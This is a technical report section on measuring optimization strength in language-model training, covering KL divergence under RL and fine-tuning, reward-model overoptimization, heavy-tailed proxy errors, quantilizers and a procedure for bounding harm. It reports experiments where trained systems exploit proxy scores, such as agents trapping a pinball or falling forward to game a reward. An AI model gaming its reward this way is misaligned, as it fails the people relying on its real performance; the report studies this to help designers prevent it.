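In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. They trained dozens of versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with different settings. The reinforcement-learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, these models diverged less from the starting model than the supervised ones and kept more of their old abilities.

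To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues tried four training methods on the science questions. The two that learned from the model's own answers moved the model less than the two that learned from outside examples. The source of the answers mattered more than whether training penalized mistakes, since one of the first two methods used only correct answers and one of the other two also penalized incorrect ones.

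Their theory begins with the pass-or-fail case, where the always-passing distribution closest to the base model consists of the base model's own passing answers. They prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-passing distribution that the model can represent. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

Actual runs can diverge more than this minimum. In a small experiment, a network labelled handwritten digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Fine-tuning on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, so its KL divergence is a better guide to how much selection a task needs than ordinary fine-tuning's, but it can still be too high.

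Their main measure of divergence averages over the base model's outputs, whereas the one used for the curves in this report averages over the new model's. In the earlier example where a one-in-a-million harm rises to 18%, this report's KL divergence is 2 nats, but theirs is only 0.2. Theirs also becomes infinite if the new model stops producing even one answer that the base model gives, as when a filter removes every failure. Their measure suits the study of forgetting, but a designer cannot put it on a performance curve or compare it with the permitted selection.

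The same reversed measure appears in Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, which gives values for two small models, estimated from 100 examples each:

| Task | Llama 1B, GRPO | Llama 1B, fine-tuning | Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2.6 | 61.1 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| General knowledge | 4.1 | 48.4 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | 1,254.7 | 34.9 | 846.6 |

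GRPO produced far less divergence than fine-tuning on every task. The runs were not matched for accuracy, so the table cannot show how much divergence a given level of performance requires. Divergence also varied by task. Under the same method, training on the arithmetic puzzles moved the Qwen model almost 90 times as far as training on the general-knowledge questions.

The two papers differ on how well this divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found a close relationship in the digit experiment and a weaker one in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 and found that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. They also found that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to the gain or the forgetting.

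### Trained models against repeated sampling

We can avoid measuring KL divergence by counting how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides data for this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved in 1 or 256 attempts over the course of a GRPO run on competition mathematics.

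| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training greatly improved the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems than any of the models trained from it. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover across several model families. On a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

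Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes on later attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems. The model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

The fall in 256-attempt results also shows that part of the divergence went into changes that made the model worse at some problems. Selection with a perfect checker would have raised the pass rate on every problem that the base model can solve, which would also have improved the 256-attempt results.

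#### Converting one attempt into base-model draws

For a single problem with base pass rate p and trained pass rate t, the number of base-model draws that gives the same chance of success with a perfect checker is

k = ln(1 − t)/ln(1 − p).

If training raises the pass rate from 5% to 50%, k is 13.5. The required selection is log2(50/5) = 3.3 bits.

For a whole benchmark, the designer looks for the k at which the base model's coverage matches the trained model's single-attempt result. Yue and colleagues report the base model's results at 1 and 256 attempts, and a beta distribution of pass rates fitted to those two points can estimate coverage between them. By this estimate, the base model needs between five and six attempts to match the trained model's 28.3% on the test problems, and about 19 to match its 42.5% on the training problems. Using the average pass rate of 10.2% for every test problem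 would lower the first estimate to about three.

By this measure, 450 steps of training amounted to less than 3 bits of selection on new problems. Best-of-256 with a perfect checker would use at most 8 bits and solve 69.1% of the problems. Unlike best-of-n, though, the trained model doesn't need a checker to identify the correct answer, which is an advantage in practice.

#### When the base model almost never succeeds

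The conversion gives no number when the base model has no recorded successes. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the test tasks, even with eight attempts at each. Fine-tuning raised the success rate to 10.0%, and the paper's reinforcement-learning method then raised it to 24.8%. That second step needed about 1.3 bits on average, but the results give no estimate for the whole improvement from the original model.

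This is partial evidence against the view that training only brings out what the base model can already do. Fine-tuning made the first successes possible, and outside examples can teach a model things it would almost never produce on its own. Yue and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved problems that its base model could not.

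Other critics reply that the reinforcement-learning runs were too short, citing prolonged training as a counterexample. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model could surpass its base model with much more training. Their models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and results at that scale provide little evidence about the limits of current systems.

The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Their sampling also removed the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer missing from their data could still have some probability under the full model. A long run of failures puts a lower bound on the required selection whether or not the ability is new, so a designer doesn't have to settle that question.

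A successful training run can give an upper bound on the selection a task needs. Suppose a trained model passes every time at a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original base model. The minimum divergence needed to pass every time is ln(1/p), where p is the base model's pass rate. This can be at most 20 nats, so the base model passed at least 1 in 485 million times and the task needs at most 28.9 bits. Ordinary sampling would almost never find a success that rare. The KL divergence must be averaged over the trained model's answers and include any earlier fine-tuning.

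Few runs start from such rare successes, however, so training runs provide the least evidence about the tasks that need the most selection. GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) prove under simplified assumptions that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the model's token budget shrinks relative to the average number of tokens it takes to reach a solution. Their theory does not cover problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

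### Divergence in recent reasoning runs

Researchers who train models to reason often drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, leaves it out because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge far from the initial model. The runs by Yue and colleagues in the table above also had no penalty.

Experiments on the penalty have had mixed results:

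- *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write code for graphics processors, found that the reward levelled off with a penalty coefficient of 0.001.
- *APO* (2025), on models that reason about images, found faster progress without the penalty, but performance later declined and the model forgot more of its general knowledge.
- *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* found no noticeable effect on training.

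A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 limits selection only weakly. Raising a pass rate from one in a million to 100% takes 13.8 nats of divergence, which incurs a penalty of 0.014 against a reward of 1 for passing. Jia and colleagues calculate that the ideal result under this penalty multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model trained with a KL penalty stayed close to its base model.

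Some runs move the reference as well. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets the reference to a more recent version of the model so that training can continue longer. The penalty then measures only the distance since the last reset, and adding up those distances can greatly underestimate the distance from the original model. Suppose five stages each shift a bell-shaped score by one standard deviation through tilting. The five KL divergences of 0.5 nats add up to 2.5 nats, but the final model is five standard deviations from the start, which is a KL divergence of 12.5 nats.

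A penalty coefficient or an accuracy score can't replace a measurement of the divergence. Bai and colleagues published a typical range for their 2022 models, with enough context to interpret it, including the penalty and the length limits. For a recent reasoning model, a designer would need the total KL divergence from the original base model over a whole answer, broken down by task. If both the base model and the trained model have open weights, anyone can estimate this by sampling answers from the trained model and computing their probabilities under both models. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on the developer to measure and publish it.

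## Experiments that check selected outputs against a truer measure

A training curve usually plots a proxy score, such as the output of a learned reward model. Selection raises that score whether or not the outputs improve, so a designer who reads the required selection off the curve may get an estimate that is too low. The designer may even get an estimate for a target that selection by that score can never reach. To check, researchers select outputs by the proxy score and grade them with a better measure.

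### A larger reward model in place of people

For most written answers the best measure is human judgement, but a full curve would need a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation and are far weaker than current ones, but later work still builds on the design:

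1. A language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions.
2. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters marked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices from 90,000 of the pairs. Their outputs were the proxy scores.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning selected replies by a proxy score, and the gold model graded the results.

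Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged zero and rescaled them to a variance of 1. As selection grew stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β·ln d)

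The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast performance improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so the evidence for them is how well they predict. When they chose the best-of-n formula, they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right for very small divergences, because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

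### The peak of the true curve

For best-of-n, the slope of the true curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β·e^(α/β − 1).

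No amount of selection by that proxy and method gets above the peak, so a target above it has no required selection at all. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, and that the proxy score rises by exactly d. (Real proxy scores were only roughly linear in d.) The curves then look like this:

| n | Worst-case bits | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
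| 100 | 6.64 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 10.45 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

If the target is a gain of 1.5, the proxy curve reaches it at best-of-25, or 4.64 bits, which is within the designer's limit of 6.64 bits. But the true curve peaks at 1.25, so it never reaches the target. Reinforcement learning with the same proxy might do better and still fall short. If its constants were α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, its true curve would peak at 1.48.

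The proxy curve can also underestimate the selection needed to reach a target below the peak. For a gain of 1.2, the required selection is best-of-11, or 3.46 bits, on the proxy curve, but best-of-148 on the true curve, and the 7.21 bits this takes exceed the limit. Going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,400, the last stretch before the peak, adds only 0.07 to the true gain but multiplies the worst-case rate of harm by 14.

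The peak's height and position depend on the proxy. As Gao and colleagues made the proxies larger, the constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and for reinforcement learning they could hold α fixed while β fell. A better proxy therefore has a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence. Making the language model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, hardly moved the peak along the KL axis. The larger model started from a better score and gained less, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller model's.

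These results are averages over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the reply the proxy scored highest was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge. A gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues name this second mismatch as the main limitation of their work. A designer who is targeting human judgement cannot assume that performance on that measure peaks where the gold score does.

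The KL values for best-of-n are also calculated with the formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, so the true peak may be at a smaller divergence, though at the same n.

### Comparing methods by KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. With the example's constants, best-of-n reaches a true gain of 1.2 at 4 nats, and reinforcement learning reaches it at 11.2 nats. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In the reinforcement-learning runs, each update built on the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

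Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gave clean trends within each one. A designer therefore cannot find the peak with a low-compute best-of-n experiment and then stop a reinforcement-learning run at the same KL divergence. Stopping at the same proxy score would be a better guess, because the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against that score. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked higher than best-of-n.

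In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score, so its effect on true performance was much like that of stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### Why true performance falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to produce a peak. Suppose the proxy score is the true measure V plus an independent error X, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that

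expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real. The true curve is lower than the proxy curve but never turns down. A true gain of two standard deviations still takes more selection with this score than with a perfect one, 7.4 bits of quantile selection instead of 4.1.

Large, rare errors do more damage. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for one output in 1,000, chosen regardless of quality, which it overrates by 20 points. Quantile selection then gives:

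| Fraction kept | Bits | Average proxy score | Average true measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | 3.32 | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Best hundredth | 6.64 | 4.43 | 2.43 |
| Best five-hundredth | 8.97 | 11.7 | 1.68 |
| Best thousandth | 9.97 | 20.0 | 0 |

When selection keeps only the top-scoring thousandth of outputs, all of them are overrated, and the average true measure has fallen back to its level before selection. Because the overrated outputs all share the same error, even stricter selection would rank them by quality and recover some of the gain.

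Selecting harder on a proxy can erase the gain in the true measure when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts any output whose proxy score, the sum of the true measure and an error, exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantile selection. They assume that the error is independent of the true measure and has a heavy tail, and that the tail of the true measure is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the average true measure of the accepted outputs returns to the base distribution's average, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the size of that error carries hardly any information about the true measure. If the error is independent but its tail falls fast enough, the average true measure grows without limit, as long as the true measure has no upper bound.

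Limiting the KL divergence may not prevent the first outcome. Kwa and colleagues imagine a system that can adjust how good its ordinary outputs are, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once large errors supply most of the score, the system gains more by exploiting still larger ones than by maintaining quality. They think the true measure would probably end up near its base level, though they do not prove this and note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

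These theorems imply that independent errors with light tails should not make true performance fall. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, yet true performance fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In their example, outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have noisy scores, and all others have exact ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from the outputs with noisy scores. Under very strong selection, the average true measure therefore cannot exceed one standard deviation above the average, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing.

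Gao and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. A reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and selection then finds answers so long that the rule no longer holds. A designer can't rule out such errors by testing the proxy on typical outputs, because the rule works for those. Under tilting, the advantage of an overrated output grows exponentially with the strength of selection, according to the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

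### How much selection the training data can support

The peak also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data gave better results, but they found no clean scaling law for its effect. In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the true gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K). The KL budget therefore limits the gain until K reaches about log M, after which increasing the gain requires more comparisons.

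In their theory, there is a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A system receives the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses, then picks a relevant response. The upper bound on its gain has two parts.

The half about the KL budget is the entropy inequality again, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The half about data counts what the system can know:

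1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The system has no information about the rest, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt.
3. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws. Averaging exponentials, as in the proof of the earlier ceiling, shows that this is at most σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

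Both limits apply, so the smaller one governs.

To show that a system can come close, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The system takes a random group of up to e^K relevant responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. When the budget and the data are both large, its gain approaches σ√(2·min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). The same law holds when the comparisons are noisy, if the system ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

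The two bounds on the gain are within a factor of √2 of each other, but they imply very different amounts of data for the same target. If one response in 100 is relevant to a given prompt, the upper bound implies that a gain of 3σ takes at least 4,450 comparisons, while the leading term for the construction gives about 40 million. The law is therefore more useful for predicting how the gain grows than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

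#### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with newer and larger models than Gao and colleagues had. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true measure, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average true gain across all values of n.

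For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the line in √(log M). For the larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √(log M), which explained 97.0% to 98.9%.

The researchers then added noise to the labels, which changed about a third of them. The fits fell to around 95% or 96%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. So the data clearly support very slow growth but don't always identify its exact form. The law also held even though the true rewards on the four prompts they examined were not normally distributed.

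The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also used tilting to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning instead of training a model, and the proxies' scores might be wrong in other ways on a trained model's outputs.

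#### Choosing the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K misses possible improvements, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule can't determine K by itself. A designer could use a trusted measure once to find the K where performance peaks, then use the rule to adjust K when the dataset grows. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most 2.3 more nats by the upper bound, and about half that by the construction. If performance peaked at 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons, a designer with 100,000 might try 6 to 7 nats and then measure again.

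Measuring the selected outputs again is important because the theory explains why the true curve flattens but not why it falls. The proxy in the construction scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so selecting harder can stop helping but on average never hurts. A real reward model may be confidently wrong about responses unlike its training data, and a larger budget then lowers the true reward.

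### Smoothing best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues studied whether soft best-of-n protects against errors in the proxy. This method picks one of the n draws at random, with a preference for high scores. The parameter β sets the strength of that preference, where 0 gives a random draw and a very large value gives ordinary best-of-n. They replaced each score with its rank under the base distribution, a number between 0 and 1.

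They prove that the KL divergence is at most the natural logarithm of n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)). The fraction inside the logarithm is also a ratio cap, the most times as likely that selection can make any output. An output reaches the cap when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. For n = 100 and β = 3, the cap is 16.9, or 4.1 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for best-of-100.

Smoothing gives up some of the score in exchange. With n = 100 and β = 3, the average rank falls from 0.99 to about 0.72. When scores are evenly spread ranks, the largest factor is actually about 3.1, and quantile selection with that factor would give an average rank of 0.84. Quantile selection is therefore still the better choice if the designer only cares about capping the ratio.

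The case for smoothing rests on Aminian and colleagues' bounds on how far the true reward falls short of always giving the best answer. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound depends on the proxy's largest error on any output. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average of the squared errors, which gives large errors more weight as β rises, plus a term proportional to 1/β. If a few errors are huge and most are small, soft best-of-n has the smaller bound at some intermediate β.

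But a method with a smaller bound on its shortfall does not necessarily perform better. In one of their numerical examples, rewards are 0 or 1, the base model gives a best answer 5% of the time, and n is 256. If the proxy is wrong on 5% of outputs, the formulas bound the shortfall by 9.3 for best-of-n and by about 5.2 for the best choice of β. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any possible result.

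In the experiments, a language model with a billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected replies were. With a weak reward model as the proxy, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, up to 256, and smoothing reduced the damage. But average scores stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas selection by a strong reward model raised them to around 0.8, so smoothing could not replace a good proxy. The researchers also tried a range of values for β and compared the results using the judge, so a designer without such a judge would not know which value to use.

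Whether best-of-n needs this correction depends partly on the true measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats another. It proves that, under mild conditions on the base model and the reward model, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate. Selecting too hard can still exploit the reward model's errors, and the paper proposes a variant that provably prevents this. Win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is, so a designer worried about rare, severe failures would need a different measure.

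### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

The studies so far selected among a language model's replies. Carey trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing simple games, which comes closer to Taylor's original idea of mild selection from human behaviour. Carey also presents theorems about when quantilizing is the best choice.

The earlier discussion of Taylor's bound gave Carey's results for a hidden remainder that is never positive, where quantilizing has a guarantee, and for one without limits, where only imitation has one. The theorems also cover two other ranges:

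- If the remainder can be positive but never exceeds some c, and has no lower limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Expected true performance is at least the expected score minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q, where k limits the demonstrations' average hidden loss.
- If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper limit, either plain imitation or choosing the highest-scoring action gives the best guarantee.

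The term in c can be expensive. At q = 0.1, a possible hidden bonus of 1 point lowers the guarantee by 9 points.

Carey then built three environments in which the score differs from the true measure:

| Environment | Demonstrations | Score | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | How quickly it reaches the goal |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | How long it keeps going and how far it travels |
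| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by score, kept the best fraction q and trained a network to imitate them. One comparison system imitated all the demonstrations, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize the score.

In all three environments, reinforcement learning achieved a high score but low true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true performance in every environment.

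In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q improved on it little. In the other two environments, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball should have been the most favourable case, because the guarantee for quantilizers requires the hidden remainder to have an upper limit, and it has one only in that environment.

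A shortage of data may explain part of this. The best 1% is about four demonstrations out of 380, or nine out of 901, which is too few to teach a network a game reliably. Hopper's best 1% was about 38. Hopper's score also helped, because robots that leaned forward in the demonstrations tended to travel farther. A designer can look for such a relationship before training by checking whether the true measure rises among the highest-scoring demonstrations.

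The paper describes its settings inconsistently. The methods text gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5, while the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discussion also mentions 0.01, so the figure is probably right. The difference matters because the one clear success came at 0.01, or 6.64 bits, outside the range in the methods text.

The trained systems also did not strictly satisfy Taylor's bound. A network that imitates the best demonstrations only approximates quantile selection, and its mistakes can lead to actions that no demonstrator took, which the bound does not cover. In Hopper, the demonstrators pushed each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained system applied the average of its predictions, so it could use forces that were not in the data. Carey's results are therefore evidence about imitating selected demonstrations, and do not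 show how well an exact quantilizer would have done.

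## When the required selection exceeds the permitted amount

To find out whether a task fits within the limit, a designer can follow five steps:

1. Set the target on the true measure, such as an average mark of 80 from expert graders.
2. Choose a selection method and express its strength as a worst-case number of bits, since Taylor's bound depends on the ratio cap.
3. Draw a pool of outputs from the base distribution, rank them by the score, grade them with the true measure and plot the curve.
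4. Read off the selection at which the curve reaches the target, with a confidence interval.
5. Calculate the permitted selection, also with an interval, and compare the two.

For quantile selection, the third step needs few grades. The top 1% of a pool of 10,000 outputs is 100 outputs, and if their grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, grading those 100 gives their average with a standard error of 1 point. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar statistic, the tail excess, which is the average true measure of the top-ranked outputs minus the average of all outputs, and so equals the true gain from quantile selection at that fraction. The paper chooses a limit on best-of-n using half of the data and tests it on the other half, so that a lucky fluctuation in the data used to choose the limit cannot also make it pass the test.

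### Three targets and one limit

Suppose the marks follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation σ of 10, and the score ranks outputs exactly as the graders would. One in a million outputs from the base distribution is harmful, and the designer tolerates one in ten thousand, which permits 6.64 bits of selection.

| Target | Gain | Bits by quantile selection | Bits by best-of-n | Worst-case harm per million, quantile selection |
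|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.0σ | 4.11 | 4.75 | 17 |
| 86 | 2.6σ | 6.37 | 7.02 | 83 |
| 95 | 3.5σ | 10.67 | 11.3 | 1,630 |

Either method can reach the target of 80 within the limit, but only quantile selection can reach 86, by keeping the best 1.2%. Best-of-n would need about 130 draws for 86 and could cause 130 harms per million, which is too many. A designer who measured best-of-130 by its KL divergence would get 5.59 bits and wrongly approve it. No permitted method can reach 95, because a ratio cap of 100 allows a gain of at most 2.67σ.

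These figures assume an accurate score. With the noisy proxy considered earlier, whose error has the same variance as the true measure, even the 2σ gain takes 7.4 bits, which exceeds the permitted amount.

### Errors in both amounts

The designer has to estimate both the curve and the base rate of harm. Suppose the average of 60 and the standard deviation of 10 were estimated from 200 graded outputs. If the grades are normally distributed, the required gain of g standard deviations has a standard error of about √((1 + g²/2)/200). Suppose also that the harm rate was estimated from 4 harmful outputs in 4 million. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.27 to 2.56 per million, so the permitted selection is between 5.29 and 8.52 bits.

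| Target | Required bits, 95% interval | Permitted bits, 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 to 4.95 | 5.29 to 8.52 | Fits |
| 86 | 5.22 to 7.64 | 5.29 to 8.52 | Undecided |
| 95 | 8.77 to 12.76 | 5.29 to 8.52 | Does not fit |

Each interval has about a 2.5% chance of missing the true value on the side facing the other interval, so a verdict based on the two nearest ends is wrong at most about 5% of the time.

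Settling the middle case would take many samples. The best estimates leave a margin of 0.27 bits, which would disappear if the harm rate were 21% higher than estimated. Ruling out an error of that size takes about 100 harmful outputs, or 100 million samples. Even if the harm rate were known exactly, the designer would need about 4,000 graded outputs to show that the requirement is below 6.64 bits.

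Doubling the harm rate always widens the gap between required and permitted selection by 1 bit, but an error in the spread of scores, σ, has a larger effect at higher targets. If σ is 5% smaller than estimated, the selection required for a score of 86 rises from 6.37 to 6.95 bits, and for a score of 95 from 10.67 to 11.69 bits.

Often the designer will have seen no harmful outputs. It takes about 3 million outputs without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the base rate is below one in a million. Some researchers try to forecast rare harms from smaller tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated the probability of harm for each of 7,725 queries and used 30% of them to predict the risk of the worst queries among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the queries were paraphrases of only 309 originals, so the two groups may have been very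 similar. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also extrapolates from small sets of queries, but lists uncertainty estimates as a possible improvement. A forecast without an upper limit on the harm rate is not enough to set the permitted selection.

### Three kinds of failure

#### The curve reaches the target beyond the limit

For example, enough selection to reach the target of 95 would raise the bound on harm to 16 times the tolerated rate. Better estimates cannot close a gap this wide, so the designer has to change the target, the base distribution or the safety argument.

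#### The true curve peaks below the target

Raising the limit would not help in this case either, because selecting harder by the same score makes the outputs worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. The paper shows that if scores are bell-shaped and those of incorrect answers are spread widely enough, incorrect answers can dominate even when they score lower on average.

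Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Quantile selection gives:

| Bits | Share of selected answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 67% |
| 3.0 | 64% |
| 5.5 | 50% |
| 8.6 | 26% |

A target of 80% is out of reach at any strength, so the designer needs a better score.

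Gui and colleagues found a real case by changing the input to a reward model that ranked 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both the questions and the answers, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline. When it received only the answers, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by best-of-256. Replacing the question with a placeholder that kept the usual format did not produce a clear decline, so the missing information alone did not cause the drop.

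Such failures were uncommon in their wider test of 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all occurred in code generation. But that test used only 32 answers per prompt, so it could not detect a decline beyond 5 bits.

#### The pool is too small to tell

Gui and colleagues prove that an error confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking changes the result of best-of-n by at most about nδ times the range of the true measure. If the score fails only on the top 1 in 100,000 outputs, best-of-100 changes by at most 0.1% of the range, which a designer would probably not notice. In their simulations, errors with moderately heavy tails made the true curve turn down before n = 512. With lighter tails from the same family, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although theory predicts that it eventually falls back to the base average. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the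 size of the pool.

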